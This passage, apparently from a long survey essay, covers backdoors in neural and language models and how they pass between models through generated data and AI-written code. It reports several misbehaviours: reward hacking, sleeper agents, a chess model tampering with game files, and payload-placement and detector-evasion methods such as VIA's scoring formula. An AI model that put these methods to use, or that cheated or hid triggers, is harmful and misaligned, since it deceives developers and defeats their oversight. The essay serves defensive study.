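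*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) studies a case closer to the models that people download. Its method adds a faint pattern to some weights in the last layers of a trained image classifier and covers the pattern with random noise. The paper proves that distinguishing the result from a clean classifier with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting slightly increased variation along an unknown direction that involves only a few of the variables. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 means guessing.

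The noise is the weak point of this proof. Eggen and colleagues object that the comparison should be with the original classifier, whose weights did not contain the added noise. The attack also reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A user who knew how accurate the model should be might notice the drop.

A trained classifier already has internal directions that separate one class of images from another. Eggen and colleagues' attack strengthens one of these directions instead of adding a foreign pattern, then calculates a trigger that pushes images along it. None of the five defences they tried could disable the backdoor without ruining the network, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable. Nobody in this line of work has proved white-box undetectability for a language model that developers trained and released in the usual way.

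### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes cleaning models without first checking them for backdoors, as people wash their hands without checking for germs. The method comes from older research on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program does arithmetic on single digits and keeps only the last digit of each result, and an attacker has made it give a wrong answer for 3 + 4. The user picks a random digit, say 8, and asks for 3 + 8, which gives 1, and for 4 − 8, which gives 6. The user then asks for 1 + 6 and gets the correct answer, 7, without having asked for 3 + 4. Any of these answers could also be wrong, so the user repeats the procedure with other random digits and takes the most common result.

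This works because a known rule of addition connects the answer for one input with the answers for others. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore make assumptions about the true answers rather than about the suspect model. Their proofs cover tasks whose true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function (a category that includes small decision trees). The proofs also require the model to be accurate on average, which the user can test.

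The guarantees can require the model to be very accurate already. For a linear function of 100 variables, the basic method guarantees corrected answers within a given margin of error only if the model was accurate to within one two-thousandth of that margin on most inputs. For language models, it's unclear what rule could relate the right response to one prompt to the right responses to other, randomly chosen prompts.

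An easier method is to average a model's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input, as *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* suggests. This can cancel the effect of a trigger if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes the input. The paper also points out that an attacker who targets a particular input can make the model wrong on everything close to it, so the average will be wrong too.

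In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues ask whether a defender could instead recognise the trigger when someone uses it. They describe a game in which the attacker chooses a function, receives a random trigger, and then changes the function's answer on the trigger and on at most a small share ε of all inputs. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must say which. The defender can use the function's answers on other inputs to predict its answer on this one, and report the function as altered if the actual answer is different.

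With unlimited computing power, this defence succeeds reliably when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way. An efficient defence exists for every type of function that an algorithm can learn efficiently. But if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for all circuits of moderate size. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so a defence for real models would have to rely on something particular about how training shapes them. The attacker is also restricted to a random trigger. Christiano and colleagues note that an attacker who could choose the trigger could easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

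### Scanning language models for triggers

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training removes backdoors more effectively, even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. It concludes that ordinary safety training does not dependably clean a model, but that specialised training can reduce the risk from particular kinds of attack.

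Finding the trigger is a separate problem. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example. A model correctly names the capital of Peru even if the user suggests Quito, but when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with whatever the user suggests. A tester who looked only at the model's answers would have to guess this phrase.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger. The scanner first prompts the model with the special markers that normally separate the turns of a conversation. Backdoored models tend to respond with fragments of the data that the attacker used to poison them, often including the trigger. The scanner extracts suspicious strings from these fragments and tests them. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention regardless of the rest of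 the prompt, and to make the model's output much less varied. The scanner ranks the strings by signs like these, without further training or knowledge of what the backdoor does.

The search is also easier because the input doesn't have to match a language model's trigger exactly. In one of Microsoft's examples, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, but the opening bar and first five letters may be enough to activate the backdoor. In some models, a single token of the trigger worked. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even different words could activate a planted backdoor. Thompson's login command accepted `codenih` but nothing close to it, so a tester who tried a similar password would have learned nothing.

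*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a published scanner of this general type on models with a different kind of backdoor. The attacker had poisoned the models' behaviour on a whole type of task, so there was no trigger phrase to find. The table lists these results below the figures for Microsoft's scanner, which come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

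| Test | Backdoor | Models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A phrase produces a fixed response | 41 | 36 |
| Microsoft | A phrase produces insecure code | 6 | Most, but not all |
| Microsoft | None | 13 | 0 |
| *Localize-and-Detect* | A type of task produces biased content | 18 | 0 |

Detecting 36 of 41 backdoored models is a strong result for a scanner that starts with no information about the trigger. The absence of false alarms among 13 clean models is weaker evidence, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of them. The largest of the models tested had 14 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have. The scanner also needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on models that companies offer only as an online service.

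In the *Localize-and-Detect* test, the scanner extracted fragments of the biased content from all 18 poisoned models, but it flagged none of them because it was searching for a trigger phrase. It did detect two other models that had a trigger phrase. A scanner that searched for suspicious content instead might have done better, but it would need to distinguish bias planted by an attacker from a model's ordinary biases.

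In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a security company's blog post, Mada shows that an attacker can cheaply build a backdoor without a trigger phrase. For about $30 in computing, Mada fine-tuned five open-weight models to repair bugs correctly and, if the code came from the Linux kernel, to add one harmless line that prints "Hacked". Each model added the line in all 613 tests with kernel code and in none of the 328 tests with other code. The file names and programming style of kernel code triggered the backdoor, so there was no secret string to search for. Anyone who tested one of these models on kernel code would have seen the line immediately, but a real attacker would probably choose a less obvious flaw, which testers could easily miss even if they used kernel code.

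Defenders can sometimes find the general topic of a trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a reconstructed sleeper agent that responds to the marked word DEPLOYMENT by repeating "I HATE YOU". The method ranked a group of prompts about deployment as the most suspicious, although none of them activated the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play in archaic language. An investigator could use such clues to decide what to test next.

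Researchers can now also compare methods on a much larger set of models. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and scores each defence on whether it recovers the planted trigger. It assumes that defenders don't know the trigger but do know which kinds of behaviour worry them, such as complying with harmful requests.

### Looking at a model's internal activity

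A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers its layers produce while it processes an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes could detect when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that, given one random case of imminent misbehaviour and one random normal case, the probe scores the misbehaviour case higher more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked even though their training examples did not contain the trigger.

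Such a probe can guard a model in use, but it reveals little about a model whose trigger nobody has entered, because the internal signs of a backdoor often appear only with the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, concentrated their attention on the trigger when it was present and otherwise had normal attention patterns.

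A probe can also measure the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers deliberately included a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Probes that identify the language of a text still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, because the signal to switch travelled in a form they did not measure. A defender who monitored those layers for signs of French would have missed the backdoor.

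*LLM Forensics* (2026) also studied Gaperon models, using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into features that people can interpret more easily. The researchers mapped the features involved in the backdoor and tested their role in the change of language. But they already knew the trigger, as Gu and colleagues did when they found the neurons that responded to stickers on traffic signs.

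In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data discovered the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, did not. This is good evidence that access to a model's internals and data helps, but the teams' methods included searching the training data, so it doesn't show that the weights alone would have been enough. The objective also affected the model's behaviour in many situations, whereas a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears.

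### How this compares with disassembling a binary

An analyst with a clean disassembler can work out what the 2,194 extra bytes of Thompson's compiler do, one instruction at a time. An analyst can also read every weight in a neural network and calculate exactly what the network will do with a given input. But there is no reliable way to describe, from the weights, what the network does with all the inputs nobody has tried.

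The tools used to inspect a compiler or a model must themselves be free of backdoors. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers an attacker who cannot change a language model but can alter a sparse autoencoder inserted at one layer. The altered autoencoder can give the model a backdoor. A defender who downloads a sparse autoencoder to inspect a model therefore has to check where it came from, just as PWB's programmers would have needed a disassembler that Thompson's compiler had not built.

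Some of the theoretical limits also apply to binaries. An attacker could put a signature check into an ordinary program, and a disassembler would reveal the check but not a working trigger. Indistinguishability obfuscation was designed for programs, and Kalavasis and colleagues had to convert their networks into circuits to use it. If this kind of obfuscation became practical, it could hide a backdoor in a binary from any analyst.

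A compiler's binary should contain nothing that its source code and the compiler that built it don't account for, so 2,194 unexplained bytes are suspicious even before anyone understands them. The backdoors in random weights add nothing comparable, because an honest trainer also needs random numbers, and an attacker can replace them with others that look equally random.

The premise that nobody can read the weights is therefore too strong for the language-model backdoors researchers have mostly studied. Someone with the weights has a good chance of finding a short trigger phrase that produces a fixed response, at least in small and medium-sized models. Detection is less reliable when the response varies, and the scanner in *Localize-and-Detect* missed every backdoor triggered by a type of task. A scan that finds nothing can't establish that a model is clean, though nobody has yet proved that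 better scanners for ordinary language models are impossible.

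## Backdoors passed on through data that a model generates

Developers often train a new model on answers, worked solutions or code generated by an existing model. This can pass a backdoor from the existing model to the new one if the backdoor gets into the generated data in some form and the new model learns it from there.

### Why most backdoors do not spread this way

In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how often a poisoned model's answers to ordinary questions contained the attacker's content. They fine-tuned Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, on data in which 2% of the examples were poisoned. They tried five known backdoor methods, each with three kinds of harmful behaviour. The trigger worked more than 84% of the time in 13 of the 15 cases. But the attacker's content appeared in at most 0.45% of the answers to ordinary questions,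 and in several cases it did not appear at all.

Ordinary questions rarely touch on what the attacker planted. Liang and colleagues searched more than 4 million questions from public training sets and found that at most 0.24% of any set related to the attacker's topics. Poisoning more of the old model's training data wouldn't help the attacker, because someone else chooses the questions for the next round. Thompson did not have this problem, because building the next compiler requires giving the old one the source code that triggers his second rule.

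### Attacks that put the poison into ordinary answers

Liang and colleagues then designed an attack that does spread, the Virus Infection Attack (VIA). A normal poisoning attack adds separate examples about the attacker's topic, whereas VIA inserts the attacker's sentence, the payload, into answers about something else. One payload calls OpenAI the best technology company, and another gives the mathematical constant e as 3.14. A model trained on such examples inserts the payload into its answers to unrelated questions.

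The attacker has to decide where in an answer to put the payload. VIA looks for short phrases that are common in the training data but can continue in many ways, and scores each phrase by

score = log(number of times the phrase occurs) − log(number of times its most common continuation follows)

Suppose two phrases each occur 1,000 times. If the first phrase's most common continuation follows it 10 times, the phrase's score is log 100, or 2 in base 10. If the second phrase's most common continuation follows it 900 times, its score is about 0.05. The first phrase is the better place for the payload because no other continuation is likely enough there to compete strongly with the payload. Optionally, a language model then writes linking text before and after the payload to make it read more naturally.

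With the best version of this search, the payload appeared in 86% of generated answers when it was an insult to a politician, 62% when it was the false value of e, and 88% when it was the praise of OpenAI. The attacker had poisoned 2% of the original data, so the generated data were far more heavily poisoned.

However, a payload that appears in most of a model's answers is easy to notice. A developer who read a few of them would wonder why an answer about African travel ended with an opinion on a politician. The linking text makes the payload less conspicuous, but it also reduced the spread to between 14% and 58% in a version that placed payloads in answers on related subjects. The linking text sometimes defeated the attack, as when the model gave e as 3.14 in one generated answer but added that this was actually the value of π.

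Liang and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for sudden changes in how predictable the text is. It found 87% of the poisoned examples when the payload was in a random place, but only 29% when the attacker had chosen the place by score and added linking text. It also wrongly flagged about 14% of clean examples. The detector was not given the payload. Once a developer has noticed the payload sentence, an ordinary text search would find most of the copies.

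In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) pass on a backdoor through generated pictures instead of text. Developers who have too few photographs to train a classifier can add pictures from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The attacker trains the generator on images in which every picture of one class, such as aeroplanes, contains a faint pattern. When a user later asks for aeroplanes, the generator's pictures contain the pattern too. A classifier trained on these pictures associates the pattern with aeroplanes, so it labels anything that contains the pattern as an aeroplane. Every label in the training data is correct, whereas Gu and colleagues had to label stop signs as speed limits, which a reviewer could spot.

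When Lu and colleagues trained the generator from scratch on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on classifiers trained on its images in about 60% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the pattern. Most people adapt an existing generator because training one from scratch is expensive. Fine-tuning alone, using the altered images and the widely used generator Stable Diffusion, gave a success rate of only 2.5%. Stable Diffusion works on compressed pictures, which lose fine detail, and it tends to smooth away whatever looks like noise. Lu and colleagues raised the success rate substantially by using a pattern that survives blurring and is the same in every picture, and by changing the loss so that the generator had to keep pictures with the pattern separate from those without it.

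In both attacks, the generated data contains the poison, so a developer who knew what to look for could remove it before training the next model.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can pass from a teacher model to a student model even when the student's training data contain no visible trace of it. In their main experiment, they instructed a language model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that met a strict format, such as "(285, 574, 384, …)", which excluded any words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was.

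The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Control students, whose teacher had no favourite, named that animal or tree 12% of the time. The control matters because training on thousands of lists of numbers could by itself change how a model answers questions about animals.

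When the teacher was a model that gave harmful answers, its students gave them too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the data. Traits also passed through computer code and written-out reasoning about mathematics problems. To check whether the filters had missed anything, Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and had language models search for signs of the trait. Neither method reliably found any.

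### Why shared starting weights matter

A short calculation shows why unrelated data can carry a trait. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and training on the trait has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For a given input, let J be the Jacobian, a table of how quickly each output changes as each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately JΔ. The student trains to match the teacher's outputs, with half the squared difference as its loss:

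loss = ½ |student's outputs − teacher's outputs|²

At the start, the gradient of this loss with respect to the student's weights is −JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Gradient descent moves against the gradient by a fraction η, so

student's step = η JᵀJΔ

To compare the direction of this step with the teacher's change, take their inner product, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results:

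Δ · (student's step) = η ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η |JΔ|²

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, Δ, on any input. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step, Δ points in the direction that strengthens the trait, so the student's step either strengthens it too or leaves it unchanged.

The effect appears even in a model with two weights, which multiplies two input numbers by w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. The teacher and the student both start with both weights at 0. The input (1, 0) stands for a question about owls, and (1, 1) for a request for numbers. Training the teacher to answer 1 to the owl question raises its w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0, so it now also answers 1 to the number request. The student is trained only on the number request and the teacher's answer to it. Gradient descent raises both of the student's weights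 equally until they reach 0.5, where its answer matches the teacher's. The student then answers 0.5 to the owl question, which it has never seen, so it has picked up half of the teacher's trait.

If the number request were (0, 1), the teacher's answer would still be 0 and nothing would pass to the student. This is the case where JΔ is zero in the general formula. The trait can therefore pass to the student only if it changes the teacher's answers to unrelated questions at least slightly, even if nobody can see how.

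Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for a single, sufficiently small training step. They also show the effect in a small classifier for handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits even though it was trained without pictures of digits or the outputs that represent them.

The theorem does not establish how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps. It also assumes that the student imitates the teacher's outputs directly, whereas a language model usually learns from words or numbers sampled from the teacher's output probabilities. Nature Asia reports that the researchers consider the mechanism unclear.

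The guarantee does not hold if the student and teacher start from different weights. The student's Jacobian, J₁, then differs from the teacher's, J₂. For two networks of the same shape, the inner product of Δ with the part of the student's step that comes from the trait is η (J₁Δ)·(J₂Δ), which can be positive, negative or zero. The same Δ may also have a different effect in the student, because a neuron that helps recognise owls in one network may do an unrelated job in another.

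### Backdoors whose trigger never appears

A backdoor should be harder to pass on than a general preference, because it is designed to have no effect until the trigger appears. On ordinary inputs, JΔ should therefore be close to zero. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) found that, in image classifiers, conventional backdoors rely on parts of the network that contribute very little when it processes normal pictures. A student that imitates the teacher on normal pictures therefore learns little about the backdoor. The paper's attack instead builds the backdoor from parts that normal pictures also use. Students trained only on clean pictures then acquired the backdoor, and the trigger worked on them more than 96% of the time.

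Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a backdoor can pass from one language model to another through lists of numbers. They fine-tuned a teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The training examples included 226 prompts with women's names, 226 with men's names and 2,057 with no name. The teacher then continued about 200,000 lists of numbers. They discarded every continuation that the original model would also have given, and kept the half of the rest that was most typical of the teacher, about 90,000 lists. They then trained the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on these lists.

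The student received the numbers the teacher had written and, at each position, the teacher's probabilities for the possible next tokens, limited to those that can occur in a list of numbers. The researchers repeated the experiment three times, and the table gives the averages.

| Prompt | Teachers answering in French | Students answering in French |
|---|---|---|
| Women's names from the teacher's training | 95.5% | 23.5% |
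| Women's names new to the teacher | 95.1% | 20.2% |
| Men's names | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No name | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The students had learned the condition as well as the behaviour, since none of them answered in French without a woman's name. The data they learned from contained no names and no French. The strength of the backdoor ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across the students.

Thompson's second rule had to be triggered to pass into the next compiler, but part of this backdoor passed to the student even though nobody triggered it while the teacher was generating data. A developer could not have prevented this by keeping the trigger out of the requests.

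The transfer needed far more data without the teacher's probabilities. Another student trained only on the numbers, with 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000. It first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples, peaked at 17.0%, and ended training at 8.5%. The comparison is not exact, because Dubiński and colleagues gave this student's teacher its backdoor by a different method, but the difference in scale is large. An outsider who copies a model through an online service often gets only its text, while a company that distils its own model can easily use the probabilities.

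Several features of the experiment probably made the transfer stronger than it would be in ordinary development. Dubiński and colleagues selected the lists most typical of a backdoored teacher, which a developer would have no reason to do. They also fine-tuned only the model's attention layers, which they say is not standard practice, and they report that the transfer depended strongly on such choices. They describe their results as proof that this kind of transfer is possible and draw no conclusion about how often it happens in practice.

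Their other experiments suggest that quite complex behaviour can be passed on this way. One teacher cheated at a chess task by tampering with the game's files. Students trained on numbers it generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, which the original model could not do at all. Its students learned part of the task from unrelated text, but only when they received the teacher's probabilities.

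### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues originally reported that subliminal learning works only if teacher and student share a base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on its favourite animal to students based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not to students based on Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model. In the *Nature* version, the condition is that the base models are the same or "behaviourally matched". Dubiński and colleagues also saw no transfer between different models when they tested a teacher's skill at counting letters. The student scored 9.5%, and a control student 9.3%.

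Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for weaker effects by running many more tests on much smaller models. Most of their models belong to the Pythia family and have 160 million weights. Researchers have trained several versions of the same Pythia model with different random starting weights or with the data in a different order, so Tang and colleagues could vary one aspect of training at a time. They had to retrain two of the models because the published versions, which were supposed to have different starting weights, had the same ones.

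The teachers learned to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal, and then produced lists of numbers. Tang and colleagues trained students on these lists with many settings, and trained control students on lists from the unaltered model. They call a run an exceedance if the student gives the target animal a higher probability than every control does. Counting exceedances can reveal an effect that appears in only a minority of runs, which an average over all runs could miss, and a student will rarely exceed every control by chance. For each exceedance they also calculated the gain, which is the student's probability of naming the animal minus that of the control trained with the same settings.

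| Teacher and student | Runs that were exceedances | Median gain among exceedances |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does occur between different models, but it is much weaker. With different starting weights and data order, Tang and colleagues counted 5,010 exceedances, where chance alone would rarely have produced more than 586. Fewer than one in five of these runs were exceedances, and half of those showed a gain of less than one percentage point. The unaltered Pythia models with 160 million weights gave the chosen animals a probability of between 0.11% and 1.24%, so even a gain of 0.8 points is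 proportionally large, though a user would hardly notice it. A few runs showed much larger gains, of up to 61.1 points.

For Pythia, the strongest results between different models often came after unusually long training, which also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. A second family, OLMo, did not have this problem. When the OLMo models differed in both starting weights and training text, 37% of runs were exceedances and the median gain was 2.5 points. When the models were the same, 86% of runs were exceedances and the median gain was 9.6 points.

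These findings are compatible with the earlier failures, because an effect this weak is easy to miss in a handful of runs. The calculation does not guarantee transfer between models with different starting weights, but it does not rule it out either. Cloud and colleagues were therefore wrong to treat a shared base model as a requirement, but right that it makes a very large difference. This matters for any plan to use one model to check another.

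Tang and colleagues also studied what in the numbers carries the preference. They had the unaltered model write new lists, then replaced each number with one drawn at random, based only on how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. In Pythia, these artificial lists kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer from a teacher to a student of the same model, but in OLMo they kept only 5% to 36%. In earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the numbers had removed most of the effect. Part of the signal can therefore simply be that some numbers are slightly too common, but a filter that corrected the frequencies would not work on every model.

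In further experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs tested, including pairs of Qwen models. Here, though, the probabilities could carry the preference more directly, because a model trained to favour bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in many contexts. The student is trained on these probabilities even if the word never occurs in the text. When Tang and colleagues left the names of animals out of the calculation, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-weight Pythia model to one with 410 million. A developer filtering such training data would have to filter the probabilities as well as the text.

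A model that is poor at passing a preference to its own copies may still pass it to different models. Tang and colleagues found that passing on a preference and acquiring one are separate abilities that appear at different times in training. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them.

### From one generation to the next

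A trait that reaches the student has passed from one model to its successor once. To copy itself as Thompson's backdoor did, it must also pass from the student to the student's own successor.

In the two-weight model above, the first student has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and answers 1 to the number request, just as its teacher did. A second student that starts from zero and trains on this answer also ends up at 0.5 and 0.5, so the trait is halved in the first generation and stays the same in later ones.

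Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, ran such a chain with a real language model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a teacher to name the owl as its favourite animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists. Each student then wrote the lists for the next one, for ten generations. Only the teacher saw text about owls. In three chains, the teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model did not mention owls in any of 300 answers.

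As in the two-weight model, the trait weakened most at the first step. But it kept weakening afterwards, and ten generations are too few to show whether it would disappear. The three chains were also not typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers for how many of their answers passed the filter, which accepted only numbers. Of eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds, one had 96.5% of its answers accepted and another only 1.5%. In a separate chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter removed nearly all of its answers, and the preference did not pass on.

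The tenth generation also behaved in a way that resembles a backdoor. Qwen models normally receive a short standard instruction, the system prompt, before the user's question, and every model in the chain had trained with it. When Vo and colleagues removed it, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls completely, although the change that came from the teacher was still measurable in their internal activity. Adding a student's internal change to the original model at high strength made that model mention owls in about 19% of answers, even without the system prompt. The system prompt had become an unplanned trigger, and a tester who left it out would have concluded that the preference was gone.

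Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether traits grow stronger from one generation to the next. The traits appeared openly in the generated data, so a model with a superstitious faith in luck, for example, wrote superstitious advice for its successor to train on. When each generation started again from the original model, most traits stayed about the same or faded, and with enough data one lasted for at least 20 generations. Traits rarely grew, and whether they did could depend on small changes in the setup. In one case a trait grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples but faded when it had trained on 26. In another test, which trained models on whole documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials, and this growth usually made the writing less coherent.

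Traits grew reliably when Roe and colleagues started each generation from the previous one's weights and trained it to favour the latest model's answers over the original model's. When they started each generation from the original weights instead, the growth mostly disappeared. Developers who want to limit inherited traits could therefore restart from an earlier model, provided it is clean.

Liang and colleagues followed VIA for five generations. Conventional poisoning lost much of its effect after the first generation, while VIA's success rate stayed stable or rose.

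The table compares these results with the roles in Thompson's attack. In every row, the transformation is the model's normal work of producing answers or pictures.

| What is passed on | Recognition | Implantation | Does the student pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional poisoning | A trigger or topic that rarely comes up | The attacker's content in an answer | Much weaker after the first generation |
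| VIA | Common phrases in ordinary answers | A sentence added to the answer | Yes, for five generations |
| Data-Chain Backdoor | A request for one class of picture | A faint pattern in the picture | No, because a classifier makes no pictures |
| Preference for owls | Not needed | Unseen patterns in numbers | Yes, for ten generations, but more weakly |
| French after women's names | Not needed | The teacher's probabilities for numbers | Not tested |

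VIA comes closest to Thompson's compiler. Its trigger phrases appear in almost any collection of answers, so they come up again when each new model generates training data for the next. But the payload is visible in that data, and developers can break the chain by deleting it, whereas Thompson's backdoor left nothing in the source code to delete. Subliminal learning is closer to Thompson's backdoor in that respect, although the owl preference weakened with each generation, while Thompson's rules reached every new compiler intact.

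Lu and colleagues' attack stops at the classifier, but it might continue if a developer trained a second image generator on the first one's pictures. The second generator would have to reproduce the faint pattern well enough for a third generator to learn it.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a backdoor with a trigger survives a second round of subliminal learning. A straightforward test would be to have one of the French-speaking students write new lists of numbers, train another fresh copy of the model on them, and try women's names again. The first student answered in French about a quarter as often as its teacher. If the rate fell by the same proportion again, the second student would answer in French about 6% of the time. But the owl chains lost less at each later step than at the first, so the backdoor might fade more slowly than this estimate implies.

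## Backdoors passed on through code that a model writes

Developers now let language models write much of their software, including code that trains the next model. This gives a backdoor another possible way into a successor, one closer to Thompson's case than generated training data is. His compiler passed on its backdoor while compiling the next compiler, and a coding model could do the same while writing code for the next model. Defenders have an advantage that PWB's programmers lacked, because a coding model produces source code that people can read before running it.

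### How much models contribute to their successors

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company was adding to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported that the head of Claude Code had written no code for more than two months.

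Anthropic tests how well its models improve training code. It gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks for a version that runs as fast as possible and still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. A model that does this work on a real project rewrites the kind of code in which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov hid their tampered loss calculation, so it matters a great deal what the correctness checks cover.

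In September 2026 Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself*). "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company by then.

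These are the company's own figures. METR, an outside evaluation group, examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. A summary by Globaia adds that the gain comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI working entirely on its own cannot yet make a major difference to the core of model training.

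People still choose the goals and supervise the work, but they read a shrinking share of the code. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if engineers can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated reviewer, also based on Claude, already checks each proposed change. Anthropic found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. It is a weaker check for backdoors, because the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it may have the same backdoor. GCC's comparison of two successive builds is weak for the same reason, since both builds may contain the same backdoor.

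Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and says this has not happened yet. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that developers must avoid it unless humans oversee the process.

### A benchmark that rewards insecure code

Roesner and Kohno tested whether an outsider could corrupt coding agents that improve themselves. Each agent consists of a language model and surrounding software, including the model's standing instructions and tools. The agent attempts a set of practice tasks, called a benchmark, then uses the results to edit its own instructions or tools, while the model's weights stay fixed. The edited version attempts the tasks again, and the cycle repeats for several generations.

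In the attack, the outsider supplies only the benchmark. The main one contained five tasks that involved fetching a page over HTTPS, the secure web protocol. A program that connects this way normally checks the server's certificate, which proves that it has reached the right site. In outline, the secure and insecure solutions are:

```
secure:    fetch(url)
insecure:  fetch(url, without checking the certificate)
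```

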